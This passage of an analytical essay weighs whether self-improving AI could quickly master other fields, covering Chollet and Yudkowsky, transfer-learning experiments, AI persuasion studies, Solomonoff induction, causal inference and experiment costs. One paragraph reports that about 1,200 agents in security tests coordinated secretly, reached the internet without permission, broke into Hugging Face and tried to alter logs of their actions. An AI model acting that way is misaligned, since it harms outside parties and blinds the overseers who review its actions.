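François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a stronger objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence can't grow very far by itself, because it depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few intellectual challenges. Chollet thought most human intelligence was stored in civilisation, in its books, tools and science. He therefore expected civilisation as a whole to build better AI, and better brains to make little difference to the pace.

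Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he co-founded. He agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it must need a lot. One of his examples was a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Someone who knows this in advance can predict well from the first toss. Someone who knows nothing can use Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of heads after M heads and N tails as

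(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 8 heads and 3 tails, the rule gives 69%. After 146 heads and 54 tails, it gives 73%, so the general method has caught up. It would work just as well on a different coin.

Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing itself. He asked why a superhuman AI couldn't "eat the Internet" to acquire civilisation's knowledge.

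The coin example is a good answer to the claim that general learning is impossible, but coin tosses and Go games take almost no time or money. How quickly a system could learn a real field depends on how many observations it needs and how much time and money each one takes.

Chollet's claim that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in AI research is harder to defend. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had to wait for their computers, and suggested that progress might be 50 times faster. The formula for combining researchers and compute gives a similar figure, about 32 times, if the two have equal weight and σ is 1. Even a much smaller gain would mean that researchers' thinking is a significant bottleneck.

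### Reading what people have already written

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a content overhang, a large store of human knowledge that an AI hasn't yet absorbed. An AI that reached about human ability without much reading could improve quickly by working through existing books and websites, even if its algorithms were hard to improve.

Language models have confirmed that machines can absorb text at this scale. A model can train on 10 trillion words in months, while a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 230,000 years to read them. But models did this reading before reaching general intelligence. By the time an AI can do all of an expert researcher's work, it will probably have read most of the public papers and code in the field, so the sudden gain Bostrom described from reading them for the first time is no longer likely.

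Part of the overhang could remain if current models learn only some of what their training text contains. A better learning method might get more from the same papers, for instance by connecting results from two fields whose researchers rarely read each other's work. But it would not help with companies' unpublished methods or facts that nobody has discovered yet.

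## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields

A system could know everything AI research requires and still know too little to run a company or design a vaccine. Whether this gap lasted would depend on how much the system's improvements to AI also helped with other kinds of work.

### When only narrow ability accelerates

Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI ability into narrow ability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad ability, which helps produce goods and services in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow ability helps find still better algorithms. This feedback loop could therefore speed up without broad ability growing any faster.

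Even if the loop is strong enough for algorithms to accelerate, broad ability accelerates too only if the benefit that other fields get from each gain doesn't shrink too quickly. In symbols, the condition is

S + P > 1

- S is the strength of the loop, meaning the percentage by which improvements speed up when efficiency rises by 1%.
- P describes the pass-through, which is how much a 1% gain in efficiency adds to broad ability. P is the percentage by which the pass-through itself changes when efficiency rises by 1%, so it is negative if other fields benefit less and less.

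Suppose S is 1.3 and P is −0.5. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate of algorithms by 2^0.3, or 1.23, but multiplies the growth rate of broad ability by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. After ten doublings, algorithms would be improving eight times as fast as at the start, and broad ability only a quarter as fast.

P could be negative if more computing power and better algorithms were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising code, but AI lacked the data to keep up in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that P is close to zero for AI ability in general, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily with training compute over many orders of magnitude. But the index is weak evidence about messier fields.

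They also admit that the division between narrow and broad acceleration is too simple. A narrow acceleration would probably include other verifiable tasks, such as much of mathematics and programming. It could also become broad if the system discovered how to make models learn from very few examples while in use. But agents that are good at raising benchmark scores may be bad at making that kind of discovery.

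### Bostrom's six abilities

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six abilities that would let an AI system have a large effect on the world. They draw on very different knowledge, and a system would find out much sooner with some than with others whether it had done well. The last two columns are rough judgements.

| Ability | What it makes possible | Knowledge behind it | Time to get a result |
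|---|---|---|---|
| Improving intelligence | Better AI systems | Machine learning, mathematics, computer engineering | Seconds to months |
| Strategy | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Forecasting, history, law, how institutions make decisions | Months to decades |
| Social influence | Winning people's support | Psychology, rhetoric, languages, facts about the issue | Minutes for one conversation |
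| Hacking | Control of other people's computers | Operating systems, networks, cryptography, common programming errors | Seconds to days |
| Technology research | New machines, materials and medicines | Physics, chemistry, biology, engineering | Days to years |
| Economic production | Income to buy whatever the system lacks | Almost every profession | Hours to years |

Bostrom thought that a system good enough at improving intelligence could use that ability to acquire the other five. This assumption may not hold under the model of narrow and broad ability. Current systems partly test the assumption, because they are already strong at the technical parts of AI research.

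### Mathematics and computer security

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. Both fields resemble AI research in that the work happens on a computer and a program can often check the result.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to mark them. That is manageable for a competition but much harder for research, where a long proof can contain a mistake that takes experts months to find. So the number of proofs an AI has written doesn't reliably show how many theorems it has proved, unless proof-checking software has confirmed the proofs.

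In security, some striking evidence comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of security tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

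This shows that agents can break into a real company's systems, but not how they compare with human experts, since few human teams have 1,200 members. Of the abilities on Bostrom's list, security probably gains most from progress in AI research, because both fields depend on understanding large amounts of code.

### Persuasion

AI already beats experts at persuading people by text, a skill that looks much less like programming. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

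AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control group. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In Bostrom's terms, this is a speed advantage, not evidence of quality superintelligence. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate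 ones, so a system could become more persuasive without knowing more.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

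These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and four and a half months after the donation experiment, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were also paid volunteers exchanging text with strangers. Professional persuaders might do better in person or with people who already trust them, and getting an extra 14 pence from someone doesn't show that an AI could lead a political movement.

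Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models with written instructions rather than systems built for persuasion. Their study is good evidence that broad training can produce expert performance in a field where no program can check the results.

### Strategy and forecasting

Strategy is harder to test because a plan may take years to succeed or fail, and nobody sees what would have happened under another plan. Forecasting is easier to score because each question eventually has an answer, but it can take hundreds of questions to tell skill from luck, as with benchmark scores.

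A developer could train a model to forecast using past events, whose outcomes are known. But the model must not have read about those outcomes, or it will learn to recall them instead of predicting them. This limits the number of usable questions. Good forecasts also aren't enough for a good strategy, because its success depends on how opponents react to it.

### Long tasks on a computer

No single test can cover all the jobs in economic production, but most office work involves using ordinary software for hours at a time. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) includes 108 tasks of this kind, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

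In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and a bank account. A new message changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. Tasks average about 27 checks. The benchmark gives partial credit, but its main score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every check.

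In June 2026 the best system, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. The same model scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. The model could operate the software, but agents tended to forget constraints, miss new information, guess when they should have asked, and skip the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

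Full completion is a demanding standard. If an agent passed each of 27 checks 95% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would complete only 25% of tasks. But a partly correct expense claim may be useless, and somebody has to find the error.

Later systems do better, though the scores are hard to compare. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists that score as partial credit on a subset of tasks. It also lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial credit and 41.7% full completion, which Anthropic reported after changing the grading and some of the tasks. Epoch AI charts only full completion. Even if the true success rate has doubled since June, agents still fail most of these tasks, which fits Epoch AI's November finding that none of six models met the standard it expects of an employee.

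### Does training in one field help in others?

Leading developers train their models on many fields at once, so their current performance can't show whether skill in one field carries over to others. Researchers can isolate this effect by training smaller models on one subject and testing them on others.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models with strong mathematics scores and found that for most of them the gains did not carry over to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most. To check this, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers, raised its programming score from 29.7% to 40.6% and its score on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions raised its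 science score by nearly as much, but lowered its programming score to 21.9% and its instruction-following score from 69.2% to 42.3%.

A similar experiment a year later gave a less encouraging result. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems to train the same Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family. They trained another copy of the Qwen model on those problems plus 5,000 in programming. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

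| Test | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma, untrained | Gemma, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Competition programming | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
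| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on mathematics alone made the Qwen model better on 8 of the 14 tests outside mathematics and worse on 6. The Gemma model got better on 4 and worse on 10. Gemma had barely improved at mathematics, so it had little skill to carry over, but that doesn't explain why it got worse on most of the other tests.

The two studies also disagree about the same model, Qwen. Huan and colleagues found that mathematics training made it slightly better at following instructions, while Cheng and colleagues found it 6.6 points worse. Huan and colleagues' largest gain was in planning, from 10.7% to 65.4%, but most of it probably came from how they ran the test, because Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the model before any further training.

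Other results are also mixed. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), models with 3 to 4 billion parameters kept or slightly improved their programming and general reasoning after training on mathematics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), programming and science scores hardly changed, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle.

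### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues explain the differences by distinguishing between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use the strategies that solve its training problems, both on those problems and on others it treats as similar.

Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Training on mathematics rewards A and B equally but never C. In the simplest version of the theory, the trained model drops C and keeps the old balance between A and B, so it uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%. The model then finds a similar-looking task easier if it needs B, but impossible if it needs C. Qwen and Gemma may have started with different mixes of strategies, which could be why they so often moved in opposite directions.

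To test this, Cheng and colleagues sorted the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions by strategy. In 16 attempts at a question, the model used an average of 3.24 strategies before training and 2.66 afterwards. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the untrained model hadn't tried in its 16 attempts at the same question. The untrained model may have been able to use those strategies too, but only very rarely. An AI model did the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the average fell in all six sets of questions.

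### Better methods or separate lessons

Some of these findings support the view that better general learning methods improve performance in every field. Training on mathematics improved the Qwen model's science and planning, and adding programming problems improved its mathematics. On BoxNet, a puzzle that was not in the training, the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The persuasion results also support this view, although human writing contains so many arguments that a language model may have had plenty of relevant practice.

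Other findings suggest that each field needs its own data and feedback. The Qwen model gained 2.6 points in competition programming from training on mathematics alone, but 9.2 points once it also practised on programming problems. It got worse at using tools and following instructions, which its training didn't reward. *OSWorld 2.0* shows a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that is skilled at code but not reliable at long office tasks.

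On balance, the experiments suggest that models need separate training in the fields furthest from mathematics and code. But they test whether practice in one subject helps in another, not whether a better learning method would help in all of them, as the transformer did by improving language models at almost everything. The experiments also used only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Training on many subjects at once might prevent much of the forgetting.

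A better learning method could speed up work in every field and still leave some fields much slower than others. If it learned ten times as much from each example, a task that now takes 100,000 test runs would take 10,000, and one that takes 100 clinical trials would take ten. Those ten clinical trials would still be slow and expensive.

A system that excelled at AI research might not need its own skills to carry over, because it could build training tasks for another field and train a model on them. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help to design such training environments. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a similar attempt, in which a language model proposed tasks for the benchmark. The model produced many ideas quickly, but the materials were unrealistic, the steps were often unrelated, and the scoring left loopholes for agents to exploit. People designed about 90% of the final tasks, after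 learning each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself.

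## What can be reasoned out and what must be observed

Clinical trials take years no matter how good a system's training method is, so the system would master medicine much sooner if it could work out most of the answers by reasoning. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and Einstein finished general relativity, his theory of gravity, before anyone had observed the sun bending starlight by the amount the theory predicts. But he relied on measurements that other people had made over centuries.

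### The case for thought

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a superintelligence would need very little evidence. His short story *That Alien Message* takes place on an Earth where Einsteins are common. Once a second, another star becomes brighter or dimmer, and each change gives astronomers one bit of data. After a month and a half they have about half a megabyte, which looks like a picture from another universe. They study it for ten years until a second picture arrives, and then a third. From these few pictures they work out much of the other universe's physics, and the fifth picture looks almost exactly as they expect.

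Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

He accepts that one bit of data can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking one theory out of 1,024 equally likely ones therefore takes at least ten bits. But this limit is extremely generous, since half a megabyte could in principle pick one theory out of 2^4,194,304. Even so, the people in the story supplement their reasoning by reading the aliens' physics papers and sending orders to the aliens' laboratories before they build anything.

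### The ideal predictor

Yudkowsky's standard for efficient use of data comes from Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal way to predict a sequence of bits in 1964:

1. Consider every computer program whose output matches the data so far.
2. Give a program that is *l* bits long a weight of 2^(−*l*), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Predict the next bit according to the combined weight of the programs that would print it.

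Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. One is 20 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 26 bits long and prints only 1s after the sixth bit. The shorter program has 64 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 64/65, or about 98%.

Solomonoff later proved that this method learns quickly:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 ÷ 2) · K(μ)

Here μ (mu) is the rule that generates the data, which may involve chance. The error at each step is the difference between the predicted probability of a 1 and the true probability. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule. The rule for a fair coin has a very low K(μ), because a short program can compute the probabilities even though nobody can predict the tosses.

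Marcus Hutter sets out the proof in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Leaving out a constant that depends on the programming language, it goes roughly like this:

1. The true rule is among the programs, with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)). The predictor's probability for any data is therefore at least that fraction of the true probability.
2. Taking logarithms, the predictor's total expected disadvantage against someone who knows the rule is at most K(μ) · ln 2.
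3. At each step, the squared error is at most half of that step's disadvantage. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

If the shortest program for μ takes 1,000 bits, the expected total of the squared errors is at most about 347. On average, the predictor's probabilities would be off by at least 50 percentage points fewer than 1,400 times, however long the sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a stronger guarantee when the rule leaves nothing to chance. It limits the total of the errors themselves, instead of their squares, to K · ln 2, which is about 693 in this example.

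No machine can run this method exactly, though. Weighting the programs correctly requires knowing which ones will eventually print the observed data. Some programs compute for a very long time without printing anything, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general procedure can determine whether such a program ever will. A computer can approximate the method more closely by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the approximation is.

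*Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes the best-known approximation, a search method by Leonid Levin that gives short programs more computing time than long ones. Its running time roughly doubles with each extra bit in the program it is looking for, so finding a 1,000-bit program could take about 10^301 steps, more than any computer will ever perform. The bound therefore shows that the data often contain enough information, but it provides little evidence about whether a real system could extract it.

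The guarantee also assumes that one fairly simple rule generates all the data. Real data often mix a simple pattern with a lot that follows no simple rule. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, for instance, every second bit repeats the one before it, but the other bits could be anything. Solomonoff's method learns to expect these repeats, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* that for some patterns the errors on the predictable bits add up to infinity. The squared errors still have a finite total, but the paper's upper bound on that total grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program instead of in proportion to it.

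### When several theories fit

Good predictions don't require the right theory. If two theories make the same predictions, more data of the same kind can't choose between them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, shows why:

P(A | data) ÷ P(B | data) = [P(data | A) ÷ P(data | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

If the data are equally probable under theories A and B, the first ratio on the right is 1. The odds between the theories then don't change, even if the data are a thousand hours of video.

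A computational physicist applied this kind of objection to Yudkowsky's apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about half a centimetre by the second frame and 2.2 centimetres by the third. General relativity and Newton's theory both fit these positions. The positions would also fit if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, or if the camera were inside an accelerating spaceship. These last two explanations don't need an unseen planet trillions of trillions of times heavier than the apple, so someone who prefers simple theories would favour them.

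More footage wouldn't help much. According to Newton, the apple's acceleration should rise by about three parts in ten million over a metre of fall, which a webcam can't detect. Two apples half a metre apart also attract each other, but so weakly that each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with lead balls of about 160 kilograms and shield it from draughts. Early evidence for general relativity included a drift in Mercury's orbit, about a hundredth of a degree per century, that Newton's theory didn't explain.

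The physicist also tricked readers by accompanying the argument with computer-generated pictures of an apple and some grass. The code that produced them contained neither theory of gravity, so a system that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world it was looking at.

One commenter replied that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory to someone who knows enough mathematics, so a superintelligence would keep both in mind. This is close to what Yudkowsky claimed, and it seems right. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry for general relativity decades before Einstein needed it. Reasoning can produce the theories and identify the measurement that would distinguish them, but someone still has to make that measurement.

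### Seeing and doing

Even when a system can predict the data perfectly, it may not know what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose a hospital's records show that 80% of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't, and that half the patients took it. At least two explanations fit:

| | The drug works | The drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes it | A random half of patients | The half with a mild illness |
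| Recovery among those who take it | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among those who don't | 20% | 20% |
| Recovery if everyone took it | 80% | 50% |
| Recovery if nobody took it | 20% | 50% |

In the second case, mild illness makes people both more likely to take the drug and more likely to recover. If the records don't mention how ill people were, they look the same in both cases, and records from a million more patients wouldn't tell the cases apart. Solomonoff's method would predict the next record equally well in both. A trial that gave the drug to 100 patients chosen at random would almost certainly show which case is true, since about 80 would recover in the first and about 50 in the second.

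In 2022, Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published a proof of a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. It concerns three levels of question: what people observe, what would happen if they intervened, and what would have happened in a particular case under different treatment. For almost every possible set of causes, answers at one level don't determine the answers at the next. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions have a total probability of zero for causes picked at random.

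Even a perfect trial can't always answer questions at the third level. If half of the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it, the drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure half of the patients and harm the other half, because both would produce the same totals.

The theorem applies only to someone who has nothing but the data. Someone who also knew that doctors chose patients by lottery could interpret the hospital's records. A language model has read the results of many past experiments, so it can often guess which cause is responsible. That reduces the need for new experiments in well-studied fields, but much less in fields where nobody has done the relevant experiments.

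### Prediction that runs out

Sometimes a system could know every relevant law and still be unable to predict very far ahead. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting one another, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

*d* × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

days. Suppose the error doubles daily and starts at a thousandth of what is tolerable. The forecast then lasts about ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more days, and another thousandfold improvement adds ten after that. Dario Amodei makes this point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on what very capable AI could achieve. He expects even an enormous increase in computing power to extend such forecasts only slightly.

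Human affairs may have a similar limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that AI won't forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people. They think experts with simple tools already extract nearly everything predictable from the available data, although better polls would give everyone more information. Their view is hard to test because nobody can rerun an election to see how much of the result was chance. Weather is chaotic too, yet the useful range of its forecasts kept growing by about a day per decade, which is a reason to be cautious about declaring that a limit is near.

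Other problems involve no uncertainty but seem to have no shortcut. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle that required squaring a number nearly 80 trillion times, keeping only the remainder after each step. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a million computers would be no faster than one. Rivest expected it to take 35 years. A programmer named Bernard Fabrot finished in 2019 after about three and a half years. He had no better method, but chips had become faster than Rivest expected.

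A long calculation can sometimes be shortened by factoring a certain very large number, and a superintelligence might find out how to factor it. But computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems require long calculations. If accurately simulating a living cell were one of these problems, growing the cell and observing it could be faster than calculating what it would do.

### What more intelligence would buy

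Amodei tries to estimate how much these limits matter in practice. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, since hiring more of them doesn't help once there are no spare planes. The factors that he says could limit what intelligence achieves include scarce data, unpredictability, the speed of the outside world, people's laws and habits, and physical constraints such as the speed of light. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

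He is much more optimistic about biology, where he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others. A simple formula shows the difference:

total time = rounds of experiments × (thinking time + waiting time)

Suppose a project takes 50 rounds, each with a week of thinking and a week of waiting for cells to grow, for a total of 100 weeks. An AI that thought instantly would still need 50 weeks. If it also chose experiments well enough to need only ten rounds, it would finish in ten weeks, ten times faster than the original project. To finish 100 times faster, it would have to get everything right in one round.

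The tenfold guess depends on talent being scarce. Amodei's evidence is that a few people make a large share of the major discoveries, often more than one each, and that some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. This is suggestive, but hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was. Hundreds of other oddities in bacteria probably looked just as promising in the 1980s and produced nothing useful. Successful scientists may also make more discoveries partly because they get more money and equipment.

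Chan and colleagues consider the possibility that AI would not speed up technology very much even if it surpassed people in general, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and regulators have to approve the results.

### Learning by doing

Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world limits AI more strictly than Amodei thinks it does. They argue that many limits on AI's power are external, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

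In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. An agent that books flights needs experience with real airlines, confused customers and cancelled cards before it can handle them reliably. Customers may refuse to let it practise on them, and its mistakes cost money. A poor report from an AI research assistant does less damage, which he thinks is one reason such assistants became useful sooner than shopping agents.

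*Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any person after about three hours of self-play, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which took around twenty years to develop, with slow road tests at each stage.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks Narayanan whether AI could learn general skills from games, code and simulated settings, then pick up a messy real task from a few examples. He agrees that such learning, or a truly convincing simulation, would count strongly against his view. The experiments that trained models on mathematics give Cotra's idea only limited support, because those models often got worse at using tools and following instructions.

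Simulation has already removed much of the need for real trials in driving. By 2021 Waymo had driven about a thousand simulated miles for every mile on public roads. But engineers can only simulate what they know about. If nobody has noticed that a certain kind of roadwork confuses the cars, that roadwork won't be in the simulator. The graphics program that drew the apple had the same defect. It could have produced endless video, but nobody could have discovered gravity from it, because the program didn't include gravity.

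### Getting more from each experiment

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor may be that a more intelligent system would need far fewer trials. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 ingredients kills a cell culture. Testing each ingredient separately takes 1,024 cultures, but an experimenter could do it with ten. She gives each ingredient a different ten-digit binary number, then puts every ingredient whose first digit is 1 into the first culture, every ingredient whose second digit is 1 into the second, and so on. The cultures that die show which digits of the harmful ingredient's number are 1, and all ten can grow at the same time.

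Ten is also the minimum, because each culture gives one bit and it takes ten bits to identify one of 1,024 possibilities. So in this example intelligence can reduce the work a hundredfold, but no further. Real experiments give less certain results, and several ingredients may act together, so the saving would usually be smaller.

Better candidates also make experiments smaller and faster. Amodei points out that many clinical trials are large because the drugs barely work. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raised it to 90%, about 20 per group would be enough. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months, partly because they worked so well, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in two.

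However good a drug is, a trial has to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one person in 10,000. Doctors also can't learn in a month whether the drug causes cancer ten years later.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that computation can replace laboratory work on a large scale. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, many of them accurately enough to save biologists months of experiments. But it learned from about 170,000 structures determined in laboratories over decades, and no one had achieved similar accuracy from physics alone. A system could repeat this success most easily in fields that already have large, consistent collections of experimental results.

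### What one observation costs

Fields differ enormously in how long an observation takes and how much it costs. Amodei gives similar delays for biology and medicine, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Field | One observation | Delay | Cost | Can computation replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Checking a proof | Seconds | Under a cent | It already is computation |
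| Software | Running tests | Seconds to hours | Cents to dollars | It already is computation |
| AI research | Training a model | Minutes to months | Cents to many millions of dollars | It already is computation |
| Biochemistry | A reaction in a small well | Hours to days | Cents to dollars | Partly |
| Cell biology | A culture | Days to weeks | Tens to thousands of dollars | Partly |
| Chip manufacturing | A batch of test chips | Months | Millions of dollars | Partly |
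| Animal research | A study in mice | Months or more | Thousands of dollars or more | Rarely |
| Medicine | A clinical trial | Years | Millions of dollars or more | Rarely |
| Particle physics | Data from a new accelerator | Decades | Billions of dollars | No |

A self-improving system would therefore probably advance fastest in the first three fields, although the largest training runs are as slow and expensive as some laboratory work.

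Automated laboratories mostly affect the middle of the table. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein using the contents of cells instead of living cells. The laboratory ran more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds, and the model used each round's results to plan the next. The cost fell to 40% below the previous best.

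Each round averaged 6,000 reactions, far more than a person could manage by hand, so automation makes it easier to run many experiments at once. But it doesn't make the reactions faster, and there were still only six chances to learn from earlier results. The companies reported the result themselves, and it concerned one protein that is easy to measure because it glows.

An earlier project shows that a machine that also interprets the results can get them wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. It identified them mainly by scattering X-rays off them and analysing the resulting patterns. Other chemists re-examined the patterns and concluded that the laboratory hadn't made anything new. Many of the samples were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the A-Lab had assumed. Several explanations fitted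 the data, and the software picked the wrong one.

The robots in the 2026 project also needed people to prepare and load the chemicals, and to improve the laboratory procedures when something didn't work.

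## Knowledge that is unwritten, private or withheld

Experiments are slow and expensive, so a self-improving system would save years by starting from what people already know. But public text doesn't contain all of it. Some know-how exists only in the habits of the people who use it. Companies, scientists and governments keep other knowledge to themselves. A developer can also remove a subject from the training data so that a model never learns it.

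### What people can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have but haven't written down, includes many skills like this, as well as things people could easily explain if asked.

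The economist David Autor later used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had taken over some jobs and not others. A programmer has to state the rules of a task, which is impossible if nobody knows them. Machine learning removes part of this obstacle. Neural networks learned to recognise faces from millions of labelled photographs, without anyone writing down the rules. This was possible only because the photographs existed, and there is no comparable record for a lot of skilled physical work.

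Chip factories depend heavily on tacit knowledge. When Intel built a new factory for an existing process, its policy was to copy every detail of the original plant that might matter, down to the suppliers and the plumbing. This policy, called Copy Exactly, made sense because engineers couldn't be sure which details determined how many chips worked. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory, saying it couldn't find enough people with the skills to install the equipment, and planned to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan. Local unions disputed that explanation. If it was right, TSMC's manuals couldn't make up for the missing experience.

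An AI with access to a factory's sensor readings might find patterns that no engineer has put into words. It would still miss whatever the sensors don't record, such as a technician's sense that a pump sounds wrong.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can help people acquire laboratory skills. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers gave both groups goals but no instructions for reaching them.

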